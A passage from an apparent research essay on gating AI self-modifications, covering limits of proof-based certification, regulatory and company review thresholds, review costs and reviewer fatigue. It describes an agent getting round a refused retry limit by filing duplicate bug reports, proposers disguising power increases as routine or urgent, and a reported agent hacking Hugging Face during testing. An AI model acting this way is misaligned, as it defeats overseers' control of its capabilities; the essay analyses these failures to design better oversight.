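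For power, it isn't clear that m would be above zero. If any improvement counts as an increase, there may be a slightly more powerful version of the agent arbitrarily close to the current one, in which case the permitted distance would be zero. To avoid this, the developer would have to choose a level of power that counts as unsafe and show that the agent is well below it.

### Harmless changes that no proof will clear

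Even with a perfect formal statement, some harmless changes would never get a certificate. Moser and colleagues prove a parallel result for improvements. Given a fixed and sound proof checker, a program can try all possible proofs and list every pair of agents that the checker would accept. But no program can list all genuine improvements, because it would have to confirm that certain current agents never produce the right answer, however long they run. A gate that relies on a fixed checker therefore misses infinitely many improvements.

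The result also holds for power, in a slightly stronger form. Suppose the current agent is known to score 0 on Moser and colleagues' score of 1 or 0. Every improvement can then be certified by a record of the new agent outputting 1. But a harmless replacement never outputs 1, and no finite run can establish that.

Suppose every harmless replacement had a certificate that a sound checker would accept. We could then take any replacement and alternate between running it a little longer and checking more possible certificates. Eventually, either the replacement would output 1 or a valid certificate would appear. This would determine for every program whether it ever outputs 1, which is as hard as the halting problem. So some harmless replacements have no certificate. There must be infinitely many of them, because we could add a finite number to the checker as exceptions, and then every harmless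 replacement would have a certificate again.

A change can also be harmless when nobody knows how to prove it. For example, an upgrade might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and make the agent stronger only if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the upgrade will never make the agent stronger, but no proposer can certify this until somebody proves the conjecture.

A hard stop after a fixed number of steps removes the theoretical obstacle, but a certificate that records every possible run could be far too long to check. A proposer can often shorten the proof by changing the proposal. Necula and Lee note that adding checks while a program runs makes its safety easier to prove but slows it down somewhat. For example, an agent may be unable to prove that its new tool never starts more than three processes. It can run the tool inside a wrapper that counts processes and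 blocks the fourth. It then only has to prove that the wrapper works and that the tool cannot get around it.

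## Simple tests in use and what they miss

Regulators and AI companies already have to decide when a changed model needs a new review, and none of the rules below requires a proof. Some count the computing power used to make the change, and others rely on the developer's judgement. Nearly all cover changes that people make to a model, not changes that a system makes to itself. Some have a different purpose, such as deciding which company has to file which documents, but they still have to separate changes that matter from changes that don't. To compare these rules with a power classifier, we say that a rule clears a change when it requires no new review. A missed increase is then a change that makes the system more powerful but that the rule clears.

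### One third of the original training compute

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Many companies take somebody else's model and train it further, so regulators need a way to tell when such a company has become a provider itself. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the computing power, or compute, that went into training the original. The Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional cases (*General FAQ*).

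The company applies the test itself, and an annex gives two ways to estimate compute. One uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast they worked. The other uses the model's architecture and the amount of training data. For most language models, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a company trains it further on a billion tokens of its own documents, that takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or one fifteen-thousandth of the original. The company would need to train it on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

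A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed number instead, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The number is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model is in the Act's category for systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

All this is easy for a company that has its own records. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson described a related test as fairly easy for companies to assess. That test uses compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. Outsiders have more trouble applying it. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the test's compute threshold, and another 126 that might be above it.

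Freshfields describes the underlying concern as a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third fraction is a proxy for that change, and it misses many increases in power. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take very little compute. Changing the scaffold takes no training compute, so the coding agent's higher retry limit and its restarting script would both count as zero, as would a bigger budget or a new password.

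The rule also doesn't cover the company that built the model. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), any further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. If a developer's system retrained itself on the developer's own machines, the one-third test would presumably not apply, however much compute it used. This exclusion matters less for the Act, because the original provider already has duties for that model, but it makes the test a poor starting point for judging self-modifications.

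### A fourfold rise in effective compute

Until February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a different number. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff compared each model with the last one that had gone through comprehensive testing for dangerous capabilities. A model needed a new round of comprehensive testing if it was "notably more capable" than that one, meaning that either its effective compute had risen at least fourfold on automated tests in risky fields or six months of improvements from fine-tuning and other methods had accumulated. Otherwise, it needed no further testing unless the officer in charge of the policy ordered a new round, which the officer could do at any time.

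Effective compute measures a gain in performance by the extra training compute that would have produced it. Suppose that, within one family of models, each doubling of training compute cuts the error rate on some coding tests by 10%. Two doublings then leave 0.9², or 81%, of the original errors. A new model that makes 19% fewer errors than the old one therefore has four times the effective compute, whether the developer used four times as many chips or found a better algorithm.

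This measure catches more than a count of operations does, but it is harder to check. Somebody has to establish the trend from earlier models, choose the tests and decide how much weight to give each. An outsider without those models can't repeat the calculation. Anthropic described the measurement as an open research question and planned to try different methods.

The measure applies to a pretrained model, so it does not register a better scaffold. The six-month clause covered scaffolding, along with prompting and fine-tuning. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for how much these improvements added. A date is easy to check, and every improvement eventually comes up for testing, but it can go unexamined for months. For example, the scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved roughly tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's benchmark score. If a developer had added that scaffold a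 week after a full round of testing, neither clause would have required another round for nearly six months.

Shortening the interval also has a drawback. The first version of the policy set it at three months, and Anthropic found that this pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. Anthropic (2026) also lists early lapses in its log of changes to the policy. One round of tests finished three days late. More seriously, some evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low, but if testers omit such techniques, tests triggered on time can still miss an increase in capability.

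### What compute counts miss

Training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces more capability each year. In a video Anthropic made for investors before its stock-market flotation, co-founder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that make training more efficient (transcribed in Willison, 2026). With a fourfold multiplier, a developer can train the same model with 25 units of compute instead of 100, or use the 100 units to train a model that would previously have needed 400.

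Suppose a company with such a multiplier modifies someone else's model using 30% of the original training compute, which is below the European threshold. If the multiplier applies fully to this kind of training, older methods would have needed 120% of the original compute to achieve the same result. A measure of effective compute would reflect this difference because it is based on performance.

METR found something similar at the scale of a whole company when it spent 11 weeks investigating AI research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the results, which METR published on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index had grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute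 was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although people still directed the research and used the models mainly as assistants. Tracking only training compute would have missed this acceleration.

Those results concern successive models. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation produced a cleaner comparison with a single model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which does not favour any company's model, and 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the text the model keeps in view.

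Both tests used the same model with the same training compute, so the European fraction would be zero and effective compute, as Anthropic defined it, would not change. Yet the share of the benchmark that Astra missed fell from 37.3% to 0.1%. The foundation uses the lower figure for comparison with other companies' models, which is sensible for a ranking. For a power classifier, the gap between the two figures matters more, because a system that moved from the first harness to the second would have become much better at these tasks.

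Results from one benchmark don't show how much the second harness would help on other tasks. Managing a long record of past moves may matter more in interactive environments than in tasks that fit on a page. People built both harnesses, so switching between them was not a self-modification. But code that selects which text a model sees is ordinary scaffold code, and the coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine already rewrite their own scaffolds.

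### Rules without a number

Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger when it completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model it determines to be "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automated research. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

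The new rule can cover changes that the old numbers missed. Anthropic could decide that a model with a new scaffold is significantly more capable on the day it appears, rather than waiting six months. The rule also covers models that the public cannot use, which matters because METR's investigation included several unreleased ones. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump, but he thinks that argument fails once internal models are included.

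Checking the rule takes far more work, however. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the discussion of misalignment alone runs from page 17 to past page 80 and rests on eight main claims. A reader can examine the arguments but cannot easily tell whether Anthropic should have judged some other model to be significantly more capable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

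OpenAI has moved in the same direction. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The April 2025 version has no such number and instead covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include internal agents that substantially advance the state of the art and significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or adding major features. OpenAI could therefore decide that a change of harness calls for new tests. But staff have to judge what is plausible before running the tests, so they won't test a change that looks minor to them.

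California leaves a similar judgement to developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, a phrase the act does not define. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

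Outsiders can then check whether a developer followed its own criterion. If the criterion mentions only retraining, it doesn't cover a new scaffold, and the developer can add one without breaching the framework. A modified model that only the developer's staff use doesn't require a transparency report either, because the report is tied to deployment, which means making the model available to others. Large developers must separately send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months.

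### One threshold and several readings

Even a numerical threshold can require judgement. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has one for automated AI research, and it concerns the pace of progress, not a single change to a model. A company reaches it if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. The second condition is met when Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. If training normally becomes nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one and make training 81 times more effective.

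METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, but its confidence interval extends well to either side. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a few days later, on 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

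As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because the first concerns one model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading. The wording allows for this, since it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. But someone judging a particular change would get a different answer depending on whether they asked about the model or the direction of research. Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It had already revised the definition in July to exclude a case where AI sped up research greatly but other causes kept the overall pace steady.

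According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic also admitted in an earlier filing that it had not always recognised significant accelerations in model development promptly, and might fail to do so again. Anthropic's chief executive has called for legislation on the subject, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" as one of five principles. Regulators could not enforce such a limit without an agreed way to measure the speed.

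### Limiting help with AI development

In June 2026 Anthropic announced a more elaborate test, which had to be applied to each request as it arrived. Its documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, quoted by Willison, describes new safeguards against requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building pretraining software, infrastructure for training across many machines, or specialised chips. Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up their own development.

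This test sorts requests from users and doesn't compare a system before and after a change, so it is not a classifier for self-modifications. But such a classifier would face a similar difficulty, because the same work can have very different effects depending on where it is used. For example, a student, a video game company and a laboratory training a rival to Claude might all ask, in the same words, for help speeding up a matrix multiplication.

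If the safeguards detected such a request, Fable 5 would still answer it, but less well. To weaken the answer, Anthropic could alter the prompt, apply a steering vector (which pushes the model's internal activations in a chosen direction) or use a version of the model with a small amount of extra training. Users could see Anthropic's safeguards for biology and computer security but not these, and Fable 5 would not pass the request to another model. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

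If traffic means requests, 0.03% is about 300 in every million. This is how often the test would trigger the safeguards, but it doesn't show how often the test would be right. The figure would be the same whether all 300 requests came from laboratories building frontier models or most came from students. It also leaves out the requests that should have triggered the safeguards but didn't.

Hiding the result makes these errors harder to find. A researcher who gets a poor answer from Fable 5 cannot tell whether the safeguards caused it or the model made a mistake, so even false alarms would go unreported. Willison objected to this secrecy in particular, and was not keen on a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals.

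Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and educator, objected to whom Anthropic chose to restrict. As he saw it, Anthropic had the best model, allowed itself to use it for frontier research and said it would sabotage others who tried the same. Howard argued that this would advance the frontier and concentrate power. He suggested that if the laboratory with the top model really wants to slow recursive self-improvement, it should stop using the model for such work and let everyone else have access. Howard himself would rather open the technology up than slow it down. The safeguards he criticised were aimed at other organisations, so they missed the work closest to self-modification, which is Claude's work on future versions of Claude.

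There was a case for the safeguards. Anthropic pointed out that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that a rule without enforcement favours those most willing to break it. The secrecy frustrated honest researchers, but it would also have slowed determined users, who could have used visible refusals to find a wording that passed. But the research community reacted with widespread outrage, and Anthropic walked the policy back, according to an update Willison added to his post.

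The table compares these tests by how easily people can check them and which increases in power they cover. The one-third rule has the simplest arithmetic and the narrowest coverage.

| Test | Ease of checking | What it covers | Increases that can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| European one-third rule | Easy for a company with records, harder for outsiders | Large amounts of further training by another company | Cheap fine-tuning, better scaffolds, new resources or permissions, all training by the original provider |
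| Anthropic's former trigger: fourfold effective compute | Requires a trend from earlier models and a choice of tests | Better algorithms as well as more compute | Smaller gains, and gains from scaffolds |
| Anthropic's former trigger: six months | Very easy, with a calendar | All accumulated improvements in fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds | Any of these until the six months have passed |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Hard, because it depends on the company's judgement and long reports | Potentially any change, including to some internal models | Increases that staff don't recognise as significant |
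| OpenAI's April 2025 framework | Hard, because staff judge what is plausible before testing | New models, agents and significant changes in deployment | Changes that look minor beforehand |
| California's "substantially modified" | Moderate for large developers, because outsiders can compare conduct with a published criterion | Whatever the developer's criterion includes | Changes outside the criterion, and models in internal use only |
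| Fable 5 safeguards (sorted requests, not changes) | Very hard, because users could not see the result | Requests for help with frontier AI development | Unrecognised requests, and Anthropic's own use |

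## Treating a change as power-increasing until shown otherwise

Most of these rules clear a change unless it crosses a threshold or somebody judges it significant, so a change that nobody has thought about goes through. Under a cautious default, the classifier clears a change only if it has positive grounds for treating it as harmless, such as a certificate or an entry on a list of permitted edits. The gate sends everything else to a person, including every case the classifier cannot settle.

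Taken literally, "shown harmless" would mean proved harmless, and few changes come with a proof. For the rest, a developer has to decide how unlikely an increase in power must be for a change to go unreviewed.

### When a change is worth a person's time

Suppose that a change increases power with probability p, that a review costs c, and that an increase which gets through without review costs L on average. Clearing the change then has an expected cost of pL. Escalating it costs c, if we assume for now that reviewers always recognise an increase. Escalation is cheaper when

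pL > c, or p > c/L.

L is an average because many increases would do no harm, and a person would have approved them. If one unreviewed increase in a hundred leads to $50 million of damage and the others to none, L is $500,000. If each review costs $200, the developer should escalate any change whose chance of increasing power is above 1 in 2,500. If the damage were $50 billion instead, the threshold would fall to 1 in 2.5 million.

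Nobody can estimate p that finely for an edit to a prompt. When the threshold is so small, only a change with a proof, or something close to one, can get below it. The escalation rule therefore becomes the cautious default when the possible loss is very large. If the loss were infinite, the threshold would be zero and the rule would be useless, because even a proved change would go to a person in case the proof checker had a bug. A developer has to choose a finite L, mostly by guesswork.

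If reviewers recognise only a fraction r of the power increases they see, a review saves rpL instead of pL. The threshold for review then rises to c/(rL), so fewer changes are worth sending to reviewers who miss more increases.

A developer may want to exempt a class of changes from review because its record is clean. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on how much time AI saves once people have checked its work, gives a rule for this. If q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable, the exemption needs about 3/q clean audits, because a class with error rate q would still pass that many in a row about 5% of the time. For q = 1/2,500, the exemption needs 7,500 audits, which cost $1.5 million at $200 each. In general, the audits cost three times the average loss from one missed increase in power. The default would have required most of those reviews anyway, so this isn't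 all extra expense. But few kinds of self-modification will recur 7,500 times without changing enough to count as a different kind.

### Two tests compared

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed changes increase power. One test catches 95% of increases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless changes, so it misses 1 increase and escalates 19 + 98 = 117 changes. A stricter test catches 99.5% of increases and wrongly flags 40% of harmless changes, so it misses 0.1 increases on average and escalates about 412 changes. The table compares both tests with reviewing every change. It gives the total cost of reviews and missed increases, again assuming that reviewers make no mistakes and each review costs $200.

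| | First test | Stricter test | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increases missed, on average | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Changes sent to people | 117 | 412 | 1,000 |
| Cost if L is $50,000 | $73,400 | $87,400 | $200,000 |
| Cost if L is $500,000 | $523,400 | $132,400 | $200,000 |
| Cost if L is $5 million | $5,023,400 | $582,400 | $200,000 |

Each of the three options is the best choice for one value of L. The stricter test needs 295 more reviews to catch 0.9 more increases, or about 328 reviews per increase, so it is worth using if missing an increase is worse than doing 328 extra reviews. Reviewing everything instead of using the stricter test takes about 5,900 more reviews for each additional increase caught.

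These calculations depend on knowing how often each test is wrong, and missed increases are hard to count. The first test clears 883 changes, one of which increases power. If the developer rechecks 100 of them at random, there is an 89% chance that the sample excludes that one and the test appears to have missed nothing.

### Letting a second classifier add flags

A developer might have both a simple test that people have inspected and a language model that judges changes well but that nobody can inspect. The gate can use both and clear a change only if neither flags it. The language model can then add flags but not remove the simple test's flags, so using it cannot increase the number of power-increasing changes that the gate misses.

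Suppose the simple test is the first one above, and the language model catches 80% of increases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless changes. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1% of increases, or 0.2 out of 20, and false alarms rise from 98 to about 142. If the language model misses the same increase as the simple test, together they still miss 1, the same as the simple test alone.

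If the language model could also remove flags, the gate would escalate only changes that both flagged. With independent errors, false alarms would fall by 93, to about 5, but missed increases would rise by almost four, to 4.8. The developer would also have to trust the language model completely.

The add-only arrangement answers part of the argument from trust, because people need to inspect only the simple test. An attacker who took over the language model could overwhelm reviewers with false alarms but could not get a change past that test. Because the model cannot clear changes the test has flagged, even a very good model cannot shorten the queue, though it can put the most likely power increases at the top. If reviewers never reach the bottom, the changes there have to stay unapplied, because applying them would let the model's sorting clear them without review.

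### Lists of permitted changes

The simplest form of the default is a whitelist of the kinds of change that the gate applies without review. If its writers forget a harmless kind of edit, a person has to review that edit, and the writers can add it to the list the following week. A blacklist, like the growing set of rules against restarting scripts, is more dangerous because any route its writers forget stays open.

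For the coding agent, the whitelist might start with changes to the colours of a chart that only people look at. A second entry might cover restoring a version that people have already approved, but only if that version has no resource or permission that the current one lacks, since restoring it could bring back a permission that people have since removed. The entry would need another condition to exclude an older version that was better at planning. Each condition makes the list longer and harder to check, so a whitelist still involves a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

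A whitelist also has to cover the agent's notes in memory. If a person has to approve every new fact, the agent can hardly work, but if facts are exempt, instructions can get in disguised as facts. Changes to the gate or to the whitelist itself have to stay off the list, because Anderson requires the mechanism to be tamper-proof.

### A price on every alteration

A developer could penalize every change instead of listing the permitted ones. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, suggested this as one of many safeguards for an AI that is meant to stay limited. The AI would lose some utility whenever a bit flipped anywhere in the system, with a penalty that starts very small and soon gets steeper as processing grows. It would then have to weigh the gains from more intelligence against the penalty for the extra processing.

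The charge depends on activity, which is a poor measure of power. If the coding agent's scaffold stores the retry limit as a binary number, raising it from 3 (0011) to 10 (1010) flips two bits, while reformatting a file might flip thousands. The charge would reflect some of the difference later, because seven extra attempts flip many bits when they run. But a caching scheme that gave the same answers with a tenth of the computation would reduce the agent's charge, so the agent would have an incentive to increase its power this way. And unlike a gate, a charge doesn't stop a change if the agent expects the gain to exceed the charge. Kulveit proposed using it alongside other safeguards.

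Another of his safeguards concerns resources. It penalises an AI if somebody could predict the state of a distant object, such as an asteroid, from the AI's state. An AI that mined the asteroid would incur a large penalty, but one that raised its own retry limit would incur none. The safeguard is therefore suited to enormous effects and of little use for ordinary edits.

### Max Harms's cautious agent

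Some versions of the default compare a change with doing nothing, as attainable utility does. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, gives an example in which this comparison favors doing nothing even though the change has a positive expected value. An AI could create a superior copy of itself, which its owner would value at 100. There is a 40% chance of an irreversible mistake that the owner would value at −100, and there is no time to ask. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so an AI that only served its owner's preferences might go ahead. Harms wants an AI that does nothing unless the owner has already ordered the attempt and confirmed that they understood the risks.

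On those figures, caution loses the owner 20 in expected value. But the figures come from the AI, which may be flawed. If the true chance of a mistake is 55%, the expected value of going ahead is −10. An AI that overrates its own ability would make this kind of error most often when judging self-modifications, which is a good reason not to rely on its estimate alone.

Harms explains the behaviour he wants through short stories about Cora, an AI household servant, and Prince, the man she serves. He intends them to show what people should want from such an agent and doesn't claim they show how to train one. In the first story, Cora doesn't speak English and considers learning it. If she knew English, Prince could correct her with words, but studying uses energy, and there is a small chance that knowing English is a flaw she can't undo. She decides to study only when there is energy to spare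 and it won't distract anyone. Once she knows the basics, she tells Prince what she is doing and offers to stop and do her best to forget.

Learning a language is a self-modification that increases power, and Cora does it without approval. A gate that strictly followed the escalation rule would have stopped her from ever asking Prince for approval, because she needed some English to ask. She makes up for the lack of approval by reporting the change early and offering to forget what she learned. With software, a developer can improve on Cora's promise to forget by keeping a copy of the old version, though restoring it won't recall emails the new version has sent.

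Cora asks first when she can. When Prince tells her to make copies of herself to build a chip factory faster, she resists, goes ahead only after checking three times that he understands the risks, and then tests every copy. She also doesn't assume that doing nothing is safe. When she finds a candle burning in an empty room, she puts it out, because Prince can relight it but can't recover the burned wax. She then tells him, in case he had a reason for leaving it lit. By default, she chooses the option that someone else can most easily reverse, which is often, but not always, to do nothing.

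Prince eventually complains that Cora bothers him with trivial things. She asks to talk when he is free, and together they decide what she should report at once, what can wait, and what she should only write in her journal. They also set a date to check whether they have overcorrected. This is a sensible way to choose an escalation threshold because c and L are hard to estimate in advance, though Prince has only one servant to supervise.

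### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version lists self-modification as a high-risk activity, along with hacking, deception, acquiring resources and starting sub-agents. All of these are "always prohibited unless explicitly authorized". Models must not pursue computing power, data or credentials as ends in themselves, and may consider them only as means to carry out their instructions. If two of the highest-level rules conflict, the model should default to inaction.

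For longer tasks, OpenAI requires the model and the user to agree on a scope, which covers which tools the model may use, how much money it may spend and when it must stop. The scope works like a whitelist of resources and permissions, and a model that could do much better with a wider scope has to ask for one. Because the scope is partly a record with fields such as a maximum cost, ordinary software can enforce some of it.

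A developer who tells an agent to improve its own scaffold has authorised self-modification. After that, a rule based on authorisation doesn't help decide which of the agent's edits a person should see.

OpenAI published a revised version on 29 October 2026. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a model must stay within its agreed limits, such as $4,000 and 24 hours to book a trip to London, even if exceeding them would serve the user. A vague instruction doesn't widen those limits. For example, if a user wants a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family.

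Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Model Spec now makes the control of side effects a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. In the 2025 version it was a root-level principle, which no user or developer could override. The change matters for power because OpenAI's 2025 list of side effects included expanding permissions and delegating to sub-agents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change, although he quotes an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. He welcomes a new section that requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and notes a new rule against getting round restrictions by delegation or indirect action.

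A developer's written norms guide training but don't physically block anything. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not fully reflect the new version of its guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave and plays a crucial role in training, but Anthropic also accepts that Claude may not always live up to it. A read-only file stays read-only whatever the model has learned, so a cautious developer would want technical restrictions of this kind as well as written norms.

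### Reviewers who approve by habit

The cautious default relies on people to review changes, and AI can produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a set of code changes that an engineer submits for review before merging it into the shared code. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, by which time its own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

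Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. Yet engineers did not revert or fix merged changes more often than before. Perhaps the automated reviewers did the job well, or many of the earlier comments had added little. Reviewers who approved without comment may also have read the changes carefully.

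The steady repair rate offers little reassurance about a power gate, because engineers reverse a change when something breaks, and a higher retry limit breaks nothing. The study by He and colleagues also covered only one company, which was unusually well placed to adopt AI, so reviewers elsewhere may have had a harder time.

One reason OpenAI gives for not drawing an agent's scope too narrowly is that users who have to confirm trivial actions may start to confirm everything. *Counting the Bandages* has experimental evidence on a related problem, reviewers trusting the drafter too much. In 40 reviews of client briefs, the instructions gave the drafter's error rate as 3% when it was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of these reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer looked up at least one thing in every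 review, and no wrong figure reached the client.

The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft. The experiment counted each wrong figure that reached the client as 600 lost minutes, so the false rate also lost 0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes. The reviewers could still find errors, because they corrected the wrong figure in every review where they looked up a line that exposed it.

A strict classifier can lead to the same neglect even if it misleads nobody. Only 20 of the 412 changes that the stricter test escalates increase power. That is about 5%, not far from the 3% that led reviewers to skip their checks in most reviews. Suppose that reviewers catch every increase among the first test's 117 changes but only 90% of those among the 412. The first test still lets 1 increase through. Under the stricter test, the classifier misses 0.1 and reviewers miss about 2. On these figures, the stricter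 test is safer only if reviewers still catch more than about 95.5% of the increases they see under the larger load.

The developer can limit the reviewers' workload by capping the number of reviews per day and leaving the remaining changes unapplied. Planted changes would help keep reviewers alert. If the developer adds 40 known increases to the 412 changes, about 13% of what reviewers see will be real or planted increases, and the developer learns how many of the planted ones they catch. That catch rate may be too favourable because, as *Counting the Bandages* notes, planted defects can be easier to find than natural ones. The paper also cites work by Alexopoulos and colleagues on code review by language models, in which removing misleading descriptions restored defect detection but warning about them did not. A gate could similarly withhold the proposer's summary, which might describe a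 higher retry limit as routine maintenance.

### What waiting costs

A team that can do 20 careful reviews a day needs about six working days for the first test's 117 changes and 21 for the stricter test's 412. A competitor that applies everything at once can use its changes in the meantime. The delay also falls on the most valuable changes, since a working classifier holds back nearly all the increases in power and lets through changes like new chart colours. The delays add up when each change builds on the last. A one-day review after each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds would have added 80 days to the run. The company that He and colleagues studied doubled its output partly by letting automated review take over from people, and its competitors will notice that human review was the slow part.

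A developer can reduce the delay by letting the system modify itself freely inside a sealed test environment and reviewing only the version that will leave it. One review then replaces 80, though the reviewer has a much larger change to understand. The environment also has to stay sealed. According to CNA, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that one of its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. A rule binding every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage, but until there is one, a careful developer probably does fall somewhat behind.

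Waiting for review is sometimes dangerous. Suppose the agent finds a security flaw in its server and proposes a patch. Each day the flaw stays open, there is a 5% chance of a break-in that would cost $2 million. A two-day wait for review then costs about $200,000, on top of the $200 for the review. If a missed increase in power costs $5 million on average, the escalation threshold rises from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 25. Under the rule, the gate should therefore apply the patch at once if it has a 1% chance of increasing power.

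A proposer that learned this would have a reason to call everything urgent, so the estimate of the danger must come from somewhere else, such as a security team or a public list of known holes. As a third option, the developer can prepare to take the server offline until somebody has read the patch. This closes the hole without changing the agent, and it is better than the other two options if customers can do without the service for two days. If they can't, the gate could apply the patch temporarily and restore the old version unless a person approves the new one by a set date.

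### The nearest permitted substitute

Suppose a reviewer refuses to let the coding agent raise its retry limit to ten. The whitelist still lets the agent edit the template it uses to file bug reports, so it changes the template to put each bug in the queue four times, as separate reports that get three attempts each. With the same 20% chance of success per attempt, it now fixes about 93% of bugs, compared with 89% under the change the reviewer refused.

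Any search that keeps whatever changes work and get approved will favour the power increases that the classifier is worst at recognising, even if the agent isn't trying to get around a refusal. So a classifier that catches 95% of the increases among an agent's first proposals may catch a much smaller share of those it proposes after a refusal.

Refusing an effect works better than refusing a particular edit. When the reviewer turns down the higher limit, the gate can then count every attempt on the same bug, including those that come from a duplicate report, a script or another team's agent, and stop the agent after three. This is fairly easy for attempts, but much harder if the reviewer refused a prompt because it made the agent better at planning, since the gate has no simple way to measure planning. OpenAI's new rule against getting round restrictions indirectly covers such cases in principle,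 but it depends on the model identifying its second proposal as a way round the first refusal.

One of Kulveit's safeguards is meant to weaken the AI's motive to gain power. An AI rewarded for each paperclip only up to 100 has no use for a factory that makes millions. But it may still seek more power than it needs. If it maximizes the probability of reaching 100, each additional spare machine helps a little. Each addition might be small enough to pass the gate by itself, so the gate would also have to keep a running total.

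## Long sequences of changes

A gate that doesn't track the total effect of a series of changes can approve each one and still allow a large increase in power. Small gains can multiply, and changes that are harmless on their own can increase power when combined. The gate's score may also fail to measure the ability that is growing. Even a good classifier makes occasional errors, and these add up over thousands of changes.

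### Small gains that multiply

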